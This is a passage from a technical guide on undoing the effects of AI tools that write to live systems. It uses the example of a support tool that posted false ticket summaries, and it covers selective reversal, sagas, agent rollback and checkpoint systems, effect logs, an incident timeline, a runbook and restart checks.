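Some actions that people took after reading the original content may no longer make sense once it has been repaired. For example, a user may have deleted a message because of text that the repair changed. Brown and Patterson's software can't determine why the user deleted it, so it cancels the deletion, notifies the user and lets them decide whether to delete the message. Similarly, a support worker might have closed a complaint because the summary reported a promised refund. The repair program can list what staff did on each ticket after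 the summary appeared, but a person has to decide whether those actions still make sense.

Applying the method to the whole helpdesk would mean restoring it to its state at 14:05, switching to the old model and repeating everything that staff and customers had done since. The support team probably couldn't do this, because it doesn't control the helpdesk's software. Even for a company that does control its software, replaying everything can be slow.

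Eight years later, *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, described Warp, a system that reduces the work by replaying only the actions a fault might have affected. Warp applies a fix to the old code and reruns the past actions that used it. If an action gives the same result as before, the fault didn't affect it. In one test on a wiki with 100 users, Warp reran only 14 of 1,011 page visits. When the fix affected nearly every visit, the repair took about nine times as long as the original work. Warp can leave conflicts for people to settle, but only four users had to do so across six attack scenarios. Running Warp reduced the wiki's capacity by about a quarter, even when there was nothing to repair.

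The support team could adapt Warp's test by giving the stored tickets to the old model. Code can compare the root causes the two models give, but not whole summaries, because their wording varies. Reviewers could start with the tickets on which the models disagree. A root cause can still be wrong when the models agree, because both may misread the same unclear message.

*Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses rewind and replay to recover from attacks on websites. The hard part is tracing which database changes came from one malicious request while many users are active. The system does this using low-level logs. In tests on 10 web applications, it recovered data with 99.9% accuracy but slowed responses by up to 19.8%. Tracing is easier for an AI feature if its writes already carry a run ID.

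### Undoing only what the tool changed

Selective reversal leaves the rest of the database alone. For each field the tool changed, the program follows one rule:

```
for each write in the batch, newest first:
    ticket = read the ticket now

    if the field still holds the AI's value
       and no person has confirmed that value:
        restore the before-image,
            but only if the ticket's version is unchanged
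        if the helpdesk refuses:
            send the ticket to a person

    else:
        send the ticket to a person
```

On ticket 48213, for example, the program restores "delivery delay" if the field still contains "billing error". If someone has changed it to "wrong address", the program leaves it unchanged and sends the ticket to a person to check. GitHub used the same comparison to reverse its review settings.

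The check for confirmation matters because staff may have investigated the ticket and found that billing really was the cause. The ticket's history can show this if the helpdesk records when somebody saves the value unchanged or marks a summary as checked.

The order of undoing writes matters if a ticket closed twice during the 26 minutes. Suppose the tool changed "delivery delay" to "billing error" and then to "wrong item". The second write's before-image is "billing error", which is also wrong. Undoing the newest write first and then the older one brings back "delivery delay".

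Fields that depend on each other need to be restored together. If a wrong category led another agent to change the ticket's priority and serial number, restoring only the category would leave a combination of old and new values that nobody chose. If a person has edited any field in the group, the program should send the whole group to a person for review.

A before-image also shows only what the field used to contain, which may have been wrong. "Delivery delay" may have been the customer's guess, so the team may still want the repaired tool to suggest a new root cause.

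### What happens to the 1,040 summaries

Staff edits and emails overlap. Suppose 35 tickets have both. If the errors are spread evenly, the batch divides like this:

| Group | Tickets | Seriously wrong when posted | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edited nor emailed | 585 | About 88 | Hide the summary | Generate a new one with the old model |
| Emailed only | 365 | About 55 | Keep the text visible to staff with a warning | Check it, then correct the ticket and the email |
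| Edited only | 55 | About 8 | Keep the edited text with a warning | Ask the editor or a reviewer to check it |
| Edited and emailed | 35 | About 5 | Keep both versions with a warning | Check the ticket and the email separately |

The edited groups probably started with more than their share of errors, since people are more likely to edit text that looks wrong.

Hiding the 585 summaries that were neither edited nor emailed also hides about 497 without serious errors, but the tool can replace all 585 automatically. At the old model's normal error rate of 1%, about six of the new summaries would have serious errors. The program uses selective reversal for root cause fields.

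The program must not overwrite the 90 tickets that staff have edited, because some contain work that exists nowhere else. These tickets may still contain errors, so a reviewer needs to see the field's old value, the AI's text and the current text side by side. Checking all 90 takes one person three hours, though whoever edited a ticket can probably check it faster.

**Summaries emailed to customers.** These summaries should stay visible to staff, because a customer may call and quote the email. The warning should state that the customer received this text and that it may be wrong.

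About 60 of the 400 emails contain a serious error. Eight reviewers could read all 400 in an hour and 40 minutes, starting with those that mention money, dates or promises. Code can speed this up by comparing each promised refund with the billing system. When reviewers find an error, the customer should receive a short message that identifies the false statement, corrects it and explains what to do next. A person should approve the message before the tool sends it with an idempotency key.

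Reviewers will miss some errors. If they caught only a third, 40 customers would not receive a correction they needed. A general notice to all 400 would reach those customers, but it would also tell 340 people whose emails had no serious errors that their email might be wrong, and some of them would call. The notice is probably worth sending for emails that mention money, a deadline or a promise, because an uncorrected error could harm the customer. For the rest, individual corrections are enough.

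A delay before sending would have made most of this unnecessary. When delivery fails, Brown and Patterson's email server immediately tells the sender that it is still trying, but it waits, typically for four hours, before reporting a permanent failure. This gives the administrator time to fix a mistake and deliver the message. A summary of a closed ticket is rarely urgent, so the support tool could hold each email for half an hour. All 400 would then still have been waiting when the team stopped the writes at 14:31. Even a ten-minute hold would have kept about 154 from being sent.

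### Trying the repair and checking the result

The repair program is new code that changes live records, so it can cause an incident of its own. The team might run it like this:

1. Save a copy of the affected tickets as they are now, including the bad text.
2. Choose 20 tickets by hand, with some from each group and at least one that closed twice. Run the program in a mode that only lists what it would change, and read the list.
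3. Run it for real on those 20. Look at each ticket as a member of staff would see it, and check that no customer received a notification. Many helpdesks send one automatically when a ticket changes.
4. Continue in batches of 100, with a pause after each. If the helpdesk refuses more than a few changes in a batch, stop and find out why.
5. Give each change its own run ID and before-image, so that the team can undo the repair too.

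At 60 tickets a minute, the 585 hidden summaries would take about ten minutes plus the pauses.

The team should verify the result by reading the tickets from the helpdesk instead of relying on the repair program's report. Each of the 1,040 tickets should have a known status, such as "hidden", "replaced", "corrected" or "waiting for a person", and the counts should add up to 1,040. The team should also check some tickets outside the batch to confirm that the program didn't change them. Finally, someone should read a sample of the new summaries, because posting 585 more bad ones would be worse than leaving those tickets without summaries.

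### Copies in other places

The helpdesk holds only one copy of each summary. Others may survive elsewhere:

| Copy | How to find it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Search for a distinctive phrase from a hidden summary | Re-index the affected tickets |
| Cache | Open the ticket from another account or device | Clear the cache, or wait until it expires |
| Reports and exports | List the jobs that have read the tickets since 14:05 | Run them again and tell people who received the old version |
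| Other AI systems | Look up which assistants read tickets or store notes on customers | Delete the stored notes and rebuild them from the corrected tickets |
| Backups | Check which backups date from after 14:05 | Keep the list of hidden posts and apply it again after any restore |
| People | Check who opened the tickets or received an email | Tell them what was wrong |

Some connected systems keep their own copy of the data, which stays in place when the original is deleted. Vanlightly suggests publishing a corrected event for these systems, so that one that received "billing error" later receives "withdrawn" or the right value. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that passes repairs between web services and recovered from four realistic attacks. But every service involved has to support Aire. The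 support team will more likely have to contact the owner of each system and send a list of ticket numbers.

#### Other AI systems

AI systems that store notes are harder to clean up, because they may have combined several tickets into one statement. An assistant that read two false summaries might have saved "this customer often has billing errors". Deleting the summaries doesn't change that note, which may no longer show where it came from. *Always-On Agents* says a deletion has to reach the summaries and search data made from a fact, the procedures an agent learned from it, the copies other people hold and any outside action it justified. It also warns that an agent can turn a single experience into a lasting rule. A support assistant might have learned to ask about billing whenever a parcel is late.

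Returning the assistant's memory to 14:05 would remove the false notes, but it may lose everything the assistant has learned since. *ChronoMem* (2026), a version control system for agents' memory, keeps a single line of versions, and a rollback cuts off all later versions. If the stored notes list their sources, the team can delete only the notes that drew on the batch and let the assistant rebuild them.

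#### People who have read it

The team may be able to use the helpdesk's access log to find out who opened each ticket between 14:05 and the repair. Those people may have repeated the false statement to a customer or entered it in another record. A short message listing the tickets they opened, with the correct facts where the team knows them, is more useful than an announcement that some summaries were wrong.

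### When a silent deletion does more harm

Brown and Patterson's software compensates only when a repair changes something a user has already viewed. The support team can do the same. If the access log shows that nobody opened a ticket, and no other system copied its summary, the tool can remove the summary without an explanation.

Silently deleting AI-generated content doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have already read it. An employee who read in a summary that a refund was on its way will keep telling the customer so. If a colleague then looks for the summary and can't find it, neither of them can tell whether it was false or somebody deleted it by accident. A customer who quotes an email that no longer appears in the record may look dishonest.

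A visible correction prevents this. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept missing or altered messages if they received an explanation, since mail filters already replaced infected messages with a short notice. On a ticket, the notice could read: "An AI summary posted here on 3 November gave the wrong cause. The parcel was late because of a delivery delay. No refund was promised." The notice should identify the false statement, because a reader who sees only "this summary has been updated" can't tell which part was wrong.

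If the summary contained another customer's personal data, the notice should say that the text was removed and why, without repeating it. The team has to erase both the post and the copy it saved before the repair. Erasing the text doesn't undo the disclosure. Warp can't undo it either, but its logs can help find the people affected, as can the support tool's access log.

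## Automatic rollback for agents that take many steps

The support tool makes at most three writes per ticket. Other agents take dozens of steps across several systems in one task, and a failure partway through leaves the work half done. If an agent has upgraded a customer's plan but can't take the payment, it has to either finish the job or undo what it has done.

### Sagas

Databases had a similar problem long before language models. A database transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does, can delay others if it runs for a long time, because it holds on to records they need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step Tᵢ has its own compensating action, Cᵢ. If every step succeeds, the saga runs like this:

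T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the step after Tⱼ fails, the compensating actions run in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Other people and programs can see the effect of each step as soon as the step finishes. They may act on it before the saga undoes it, so a rollback doesn't always return everything to its original state.

Suppose an agent upgrades a customer from 10 users to 50 for $90. It creates a ticket, changes the user limit, charges the customer and emails a confirmation. The email fails, so the agent undoes the other three steps, starting with the charge:

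| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: create a ticket | C₁: close it as cancelled | The closed ticket and any notifications it triggered |
| T₂: raise the limit from 10 to 50 | C₂: restore 10, if nobody has changed the limit since | Any users the customer added in the meantime |
| T₃: charge $90 | C₃: refund $90 | Both entries on the statement, and perhaps a processing fee |
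| T₄: send the email (failed) | None if the mail service refused it; a correction if it may have gone out | Possibly an email confirming an upgrade that no longer exists |

The reverse order keeps the ticket open until the agent has recorded the refund on it. If the customer already has 20 users, restoring the limit of 10 could lock some of them out, so a person should decide what to do.

A full rollback is a poor response to this failure. The customer wanted the upgrade and has paid for it, so the agent should retry the email or ask a staff member to send it. Rolling back makes more sense if the charge fails. Sending the email last means the customer won't have received a false confirmation by then.

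Compensating actions can fail too. A refund may fail because the customer's card has expired, or because someone stopped the agent by revoking its credential. The refund request can also time out after the money has gone through, so each compensating action needs its own idempotency key to make retries safe. If retries don't work, a person has to take over.

### A saga service in production

Cloudflare's Workflows service runs programs with many steps and saves the result of each one. As Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau explain in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, a developer can write a rollback function beside each step. If the workflow is about to fail, Cloudflare calls these functions in the reverse of the order in which the steps started. It uses the starting order because steps that run in parallel can finish in a different order each time.

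If the step that failed has a rollback function, that function runs too. It may have to work without information the step would normally return. For example, a payment provider may have taken the money before the step failed, without returning a charge ID.

The post's own sample code handles this badly. It transfers money from Bank A to Bank B, and the rollback for Bank B does nothing if the Bank B step saved no result. If Bank B credited the money but every reply was lost, the rollback would return the money to the sender and the recipient would keep it as well. Looking up the payment at Bank B before rolling back would prevent this.

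Cloudflare can also resume a rollback after a crash. It reruns the workflow's code to rebuild the rollback functions, but reads the saved results of completed steps instead of repeating the steps.

A developer can set how often each rollback function retries. If one still fails, Cloudflare doesn't run the remaining functions, and the workflow ends in an error state. In the plan upgrade, if the refund succeeded but restoring the limit failed, the customer would keep the larger plan for free and the ticket would stay open. The post also shows older, handwritten rollback code that alerts an engineer and continues with the other steps. Continuing is safer if the remaining steps don't depend on the one that failed.

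### When the model chooses the steps

With Workflows, a developer writes each step and its rollback in advance. An agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so the developer can't write out the whole sequence beforehand.

Few researchers appear to have worked on automatic rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents*, a survey, counted 27 rollback mechanisms in 435 works. It doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and it includes benchmarks and studies of failures, which wouldn't need one. Still, it found much more work on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes.

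Five recent systems show the main approaches. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to repair faults in cloud systems and undo repairs that make things worse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds sagas to existing agents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent that gets stuck return to a checkpoint. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's changes until a program has checked the whole task. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkpoints of local files with compensating actions for outside services.

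| System | What it records | What triggers rollback | Where the undo comes from | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | The actions its agents took | A repair that makes the fault more severe | A separate undo agent | User requests that failed during a bad repair |
| RAC | Every tool call and its result | An error that retries and other tools can't fix | The developer, the tool's maker or a language model | Actions with no known compensating action |
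| AgentRewind | The agent's context and its working files | The agent's decision that it is stuck | Saved copies of the files | Network requests and calls to outside services |
| Cordon | Draft changes, waiting outside actions and the data behind them | A failed check, a refused approval or a timeout | The system discards the drafts | Anything it has already released |
| Planarian | Files, running programs and calls to outside services | A request from the user, the agent or the program running it | Code written for each type of service | Calls it has no undo for, which it refuses to make |

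### When no compensating action is known

When a tool call fails under RAC, ordinary code retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a model for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, the code undoes every completed action in reverse order and reports to the agent what it has undone. The developer or the tool's maker can specify the compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, RAC prompts a model to find one.

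Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service tasks. It succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the same kind of agent without RAC. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole saga in advance, had similar success rates. But handing a task to a person also counts as a success in this benchmark, and SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

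In a harder test, similar to the four-step example, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the agents without a rollback system in none. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs. RAC's rollback therefore isn't reliable in such cases, though three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse.

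RAC also makes the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command. There is no "unprint" command, and stopping with an error every time an agent prints something would get in the way of normal work.

In the plan upgrade, the assumption fails if the agent sends the email before it charges the customer. If the charge then fails, RAC restores the user limit and closes the ticket, but it finds no "unsend" tool, so it treats the email as harmless. RAC reports to the agent that the rollback is complete, even though the customer has a confirmation for an upgrade that didn't happen.

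The labels that Waghmare and Sufi drafted for 536 tools give a rough idea of how often this could happen. If RAC found compensating actions for only the 49 tools labelled compensatable or fully restorable, it would treat the other 487 as harmless and be wrong about 154 of them, nearly a third. The true share could be higher, because the review of a sample tended to make the labels more severe.

Planarian instead rejects any call to an outside service that it can't compensate for. This is safer but may stop an agent from doing useful work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *POLAR*. People first record how well each tool's effects can be reversed, and a program then scores each planned action from 0 to 1. If an action needs several undo steps, the weakest one sets the score. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

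POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of six models and three types of customer service task. It helped four weaker models on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale of 0 to 1. But on retail tasks, it cut the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented.

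A team can avoid both extremes by labelling its tools in advance. The agent could use read-only tools freely and, with automatic rollback, tools that have a tested compensating action. It would ask a person before using any other tool, including unlabelled ones. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi point out that, under the standard, these labels should not be trusted unless they come from a trusted source, so the team should check them itself.

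### Returning to a checkpoint

Some systems return to an earlier state instead of reversing each action separately. In STRATUS, each attempted repair is a short transaction that starts from a checkpoint. The system measures the severity of the fault, and if the repair has made it worse, the undo agent works back through the recorded actions. Kang and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

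Automatic rollback works in a cloud system because alerts and health checks show whether a repair made things worse. The support tool has no similar check to catch a summary that is plausible but false. There is also little evidence from live use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found only one study of agent applications in production. The other evidence came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

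AgentRewind saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

One test task shows why rolling back can work better than carrying on. An agent had to repair some software and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent without checkpoints later made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its software repairs and finished the task.

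On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 failed runs, each from the same point, and 30% succeeded with AgentRewind, compared with 8% when agents carried on without it. In these tests, the agent received feedback from a checking program on which requirement it had failed to meet. Agents in live use seldom get such feedback and may not detect that they need to go back. Even when they do, restoring an old checkpoint may not be enough. It would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs.

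AgentRewind can't undo a change in an external database, but Planarian can. Before each database change, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it saves the identifiers of any new rows. It saves this data in the same transaction as the change, so it can't commit the change without the data needed to undo it. A rollback first applies the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the local files and programs.

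In tests by Guo and colleagues, this added 3% to the time needed for 50 database tasks. Planarian also let an agent playing a Mario game go back after mistakes, which raised the agent's score 15-fold. So far, Planarian's compensating actions cover only SQL databases. The design also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the outside service. On a helpdesk, where staff edit the same tickets, it would need the same checks as selective reversal.

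### Holding changes back until the task is finished

Cordon avoids much of the need for compensating actions. It makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also tracks which data each change came from. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and send the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they could leak the password.

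Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks with hidden risks of this kind. Without protection, the agent made the harmful change in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it may do worse on other tasks. When the user approved every request, tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval.

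Cordon also rolled back file changes in about four milliseconds. The agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials, compared with 12 for the best method based on Git, a common version control tool.

An agent can't always hold its outside actions until the end, because one action may need the result of another. If the confirmation email has to include a receipt number, the charge must go through before the agent can write the email. Cordon can't undo the charge after releasing it, so the team still needs a refund as a compensating action. Holding actions back suits emails and posts better, because later steps seldom depend on them.

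### Repeating an action after a restore

Returning an agent to a checkpoint can create a new error. Suppose the agent raises the user limit, saves a checkpoint, charges the customer $90 and then goes wrong. Restoring the checkpoint erases the agent's record of the charge without refunding the customer. Payment is again the next step, so the agent charges the customer a second time.

An idempotency key may not prevent this. If the agent created the key after the checkpoint, the restore erases the key too, and the restored agent will probably create a new one.

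A similar mismatch hurt performance in a test by Zhuang and colleagues. In one version of AgentRewind, they restored the agent's context but not its files, so the files still contained edits made after the point to which the agent had returned. Its success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. The agent still had its notes on the failed attempt, so an agent's own summary doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem.

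The remedy is an effect log, a record of outside actions that restoring a checkpoint never changes. *Always-On Agents* recommends recording irreversible effects and reusing their results after a restore. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that uses such records to limit what a restored agent may retry. For the plan upgrade, an effect log could work like this:

1. Before the charge, ordinary code saves the customer, the order, the amount and an idempotency key in the log. It then sends the request.
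2. When the payment provider replies, the code saves the result and the charge ID.
3. After a restore, the code finds every action that the log lists as later than the checkpoint.
4. For each one, it either runs the compensating action or keeps the effect. If the customer still wants the upgrade and the amount was right, it keeps the charge. If the outcome is unknown, it looks up the payment or asks a person.
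5. It tells the agent which effects still stand. If the agent tries to charge for the same order again, the code returns the saved result instead of sending a new request.

The code should match requests by customer, order and type of action, not by their wording. If the amount has changed, it should stop and refer the request to a person, because the agent may be correcting a mistake or making a new one.

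The support tool's outbox already holds most of this information, so it can serve as the effect log if the team keeps it out of the agent's checkpoints. Planarian reduces the risk differently, by leaving the agent's context unchanged during a rollback and adding a note on what it restored. But an agent can lose that information when it shortens a long context, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval, so a log outside the agent is safer.

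A crash between sending a request and saving the reply can cause the same confusion as a restore. After such a crash, Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. A team can test both cases with a dummy payment account by stopping the agent just before and just after the charge, restoring the last checkpoint each time and counting the charges.

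## Running an incident from first alert to restored service

During an incident, a team has to choose between these mechanisms under time pressure, so it helps to agree on their order beforehand:

1. Stop the writes.
2. Choose a fallback level.
3. Preserve logs, queued writes and model versions.
4. Size the damage.
5. Repair what the tool has written.
6. Notify the people affected.
7. Find the cause.
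8. Restore the service in stages.

The team preserves evidence before repairing the damage because repairs overwrite evidence. It can stop the feature and repair the damage without knowing the cause, but it shouldn't restore the service until it has a good idea of what went wrong. Some steps overlap. For example, staff need a warning within minutes because any of them may be about to repeat a false statement to a customer.

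### The support tool's afternoon

In the invented example, the engineer on duty operates the switches, the incident lead makes the decisions, the support lead looks after staff and reviewers, and a recorder writes down what happened and when. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), SP 800-61 revision 3 from the US standards agency NIST, also suggests appointing a lead for each incident.

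| Time | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Supplier | Updates the model |
| 14:05 | Tool | Posts the first summary from the new model |
| 14:25 | Support worker | Sees that the summary on ticket 48213 blames a billing error for a late parcel, and reports it; a colleague reports another |
| 14:26 | Engineer on duty | Opens both provenance records and finds a model version that the tool wasn't using that morning |
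| 14:30 | Engineer on duty | Turns off generation and all writes |
| 14:31 | Engineer on duty | Confirms in the helpdesk's own log that writes have stopped, then calls the incident lead |
| 14:33 | Incident lead | Rates the incident at the highest severity, because customers may have received false promises |
| 14:36 | Incident lead | Chooses draft only, with the older model and no emails |
| 14:38 | Support lead | Warns staff not to rely on any summary posted since 14:05 |
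| 14:40 | Engineer on duty | Moves the 200 queued summaries out of the worker's queue, pauses the deletion of logs and backups, and asks the supplier to keep the new model version available |
| 14:45 | Engineer on duty | Lists the affected records: 1,040 posts, of which staff have edited 90 and the tool has emailed 400 |
| 14:55 | Support lead | Reports that three of 20 randomly chosen posts are seriously wrong |
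| 15:05 | Engineer on duty | Tries the repair program on 20 tickets |
| 15:15 | Engineer on duty | Starts hiding the 585 summaries that nobody edited and the tool didn't email |
| 15:15 | Support lead | Has eight reviewers start on the emails, beginning with those that mention money |
| 15:25 | Engineer on duty | Runs failed tickets through both model versions to find the cause; two support workers check new drafts |
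| 15:30 | Support lead | Approves the first corrections to customers |
| 16:00 | Incident lead | Allows posts on 5% of tickets |
| 16:55 | Support lead | Reports that reviewers have read all 400 emails |
| 17:00 | Incident lead | Raises the share to 25% |
| 18:00 | Incident lead | Raises the share to 100%, with emails still off |

The sample at 14:55 confirms a serious problem but is too small to show how large it is. With three errors in 20 posts, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%, or between 33 and 394 seriously wrong summaries in the batch. The incident lead therefore treats all 1,040 as suspect.

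The request to the supplier at 14:40 is easy to forget. If other customers complain, the supplier may withdraw the new version that evening. The team would then be unable to reproduce the fault or check whether a later version has fixed it.

The incident lead also needs to set an end date for the fallback level. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, and their examples range from hours to two weeks to permanent. Without a date, a draft-only fallback can stay in place for months because nobody remembers to review it.

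### A one-page runbook

The engineer on duty can only work this quickly if the instructions fit on one page and give the exact commands. The support tool's runbook might look like this:

```text
SUPPORT SUMMARIES: EMERGENCY RUNBOOK
Last drill: 12 October 2026
Paper copy: support desk, second drawer

STOP EVERYTHING (allow one minute)
  /support-ai set summary_generation_allowed false
  /support-ai set summary_writes_allowed false

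STOP EMAILS ONLY
  /support-ai set summary_emails_allowed false

To check that the kill switch worked, the responder filters the helpdesk log by author "AI summaries" and also checks the mail service's log. Neither should show new entries one minute after the switch is used.

IF WRITES CONTINUE, OR CHAT IS DOWN
  Phone the administrator on call: 555-0142.
  Ask them to revoke "summary-writer" (helpdesk)
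  and "summary-mail" (mail service).

CHANGE THE LEVEL
  /support-ai set summary_level LEVEL
  live          normal operation
  older_model   provider outage or bad model update
  draft         more errors than usual
  partial       missing or unreadable sources
  source_link   widespread false statements
  off           leaked data or unauthorised actions

WHO MAY DO WHAT
  Request a stop:   anyone, with "Report this summary"
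  Stop or restrict: engineer on duty or support lead,
                    without asking anybody
  Restore:          incident lead only

FIND THE AFFECTED RECORDS
  SELECT p.ticket, w.*
  FROM provenance p JOIN writes w ON w.run = p.run
  WHERE p.generated_at >= 'START OF FAULT'
    AND w.status IN ('confirmed', 'unknown');
  Not sure when it started? Use an earlier time.
```

More people are allowed to stop the tool than to restart it, because stopping it by mistake means losing some summaries, while restarting it by mistake can result in more false emails being sent.

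### Setting severity

For a feature that writes to live systems, it makes more sense to rank incidents by whether the team can undo the effects and how many people those effects have reached. Many teams rank incidents by downtime instead, which would place the support tool's incident very low because the tool answered every request until the engineer stopped it. Nelson and colleagues include recoverability among their example factors for ranking incidents, along with the effects on data and on the organisation's work.

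| Severity | Effect | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irreversible, and has reached many people | 400 emails, some with false promises | Incident lead at once; reviewers drop other work |
| 2 | Irreversible for a few people, or compensatable for many | One customer's data on another's ticket; 50 wrong charges | Incident lead within 15 minutes |
| 3 | Restorable, but affects many records | 1,000 false root causes that nobody has used | Repair the same day |
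| 4 | Restorable and limited to a few records, or no writes at all | A two-hour provider outage | Engineer on duty handles it |

The most serious write in the batch should set the severity level, so a batch that sent 400 emails should be rated on the emails even if it also changed a thousand fields that can be restored. If the team doesn't know whether anyone has read the text, it should assume that someone has, and lower the severity later if the access log shows otherwise.

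### When to restore the service

The support team could set four conditions for turning the tool back on.

**The repaired tool handles the failed cases.** The team runs tickets with confirmed errors through the older model without posting the results. The model has to receive each ticket as it was during the original run, which the engineer can check with the stored hash. Otherwise it may take the right answer from a colleague's later correction.

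The engineer should run the faulty version again on the same failed tickets as the older model. A model's output varies, so some errors disappear on a second attempt without any fix. If the faulty version gets 10 of 30 failed tickets right the second time, the older model has to get many more than 10 right to show that switching to it helps. The engineer can also use this comparison to find the cause, by changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the source data, and seeing which change removes the errors.

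**A fresh sample passes.** Rerunning the failed cases shows only whether the known errors are gone, so someone also needs to read new drafts. The sample has to be large enough to detect a partial repair. If the error rate has fallen only from 15% to 5%, a sample of 20 drafts will contain no serious errors 36% of the time. If the team instead reads 60 drafts and allows one serious error, a tool with a 5% error rate will pass 19% of the time and a healthy tool with a 1% rate will pass 88% of the time. Two people can read 60 drafts in half an hour.

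**A small share of tickets goes first.** The tool could start with tickets whose numbers end in 00 to 04, which is 5% of the total and includes a mixture of customers and topics. If the fault is still there, the harm at each stage is very different:

| Share of tickets | Posts per hour | Seriously wrong per hour at 15% | How the team checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 18 | Two people read every post |
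| 25% | 600 | 90 | The same two read every fifth post |
| 100% | 2,400 | 360 | Normal sampling |

Before the first post, the team sets the tool to turn off its own writes if two posts in a batch of 20 are seriously wrong. At a 15% error rate, the second bad post would arrive in under seven minutes on average, even at the 5% stage. The rule also has about a 10% chance of stopping a healthy tool during that first hour, which is reasonable because a false stop only causes a delay.

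The recovery steps that Nelson and colleagues recommend include checking restored systems before putting them back online and monitoring them afterwards, but not increasing traffic gradually.

By 18:00, up to 7,640 tickets will have closed without a posted summary, excluding those with a draft saved by staff. If the helpdesk can accept 20 extra summaries a minute, posting them all would take more than six hours. The 585 hidden summaries should come first because staff have already relied on some of those tickets having a summary. For the rest, the tool could write a summary only when somebody opens the ticket.

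Email sending can resume the next day, with a delay before each email goes out. The incident ends when every affected record has a final status and the recorder's notes have been written up as a review. When the supplier retires the older model, its replacement should go through the same four checks.

### What incident guidance covers

This kind of failure may not count as an incident under a company's existing process. The NIST cybersecurity guide defines an incident partly as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", but the support tool had permission to write to every ticket it damaged. The definition also covers breaches of law or security policy, so some false summaries might qualify, though all the guide's examples involve an attacker.

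Attackers have played a small part in publicly reported AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 such incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which were unintentional. Most of them predate today's language models, so the share may since have changed. *Expect the unexpected* (Kumakaw) describes how Google separates AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic, from cybersecurity incidents. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) proposes extending companies' existing incident response to cover AI malfunctions, including losses from transactions that agents carry out automatically.

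There is still no standard definition of an AI incident. The security organisation OWASP wrote in July 2025 that no widely accepted definition existed, as quoted in a presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). NIST staff were still outlining the problem in May 2026, in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Meanwhile, the support team can write its own trigger, such as two confirmed serious errors within an hour.

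NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework fits the support tool better. Under its item on stopping systems, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, organisations should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. A false summary meets that test even if no attacker caused it. The accompanying playbook suggests protocols, resources and metrics for deciding whether to stop a system, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. NIST describes the playbook as voluntary and is updating the framework.

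Neither NIST text gives much guidance on content that a tool has already posted. The item in the AI framework covers the system but doesn't mention its earlier output. The cybersecurity guide recommends notifying affected people and considering whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. But its response and recovery steps don't explain how to withdraw or correct a false statement that people have read.

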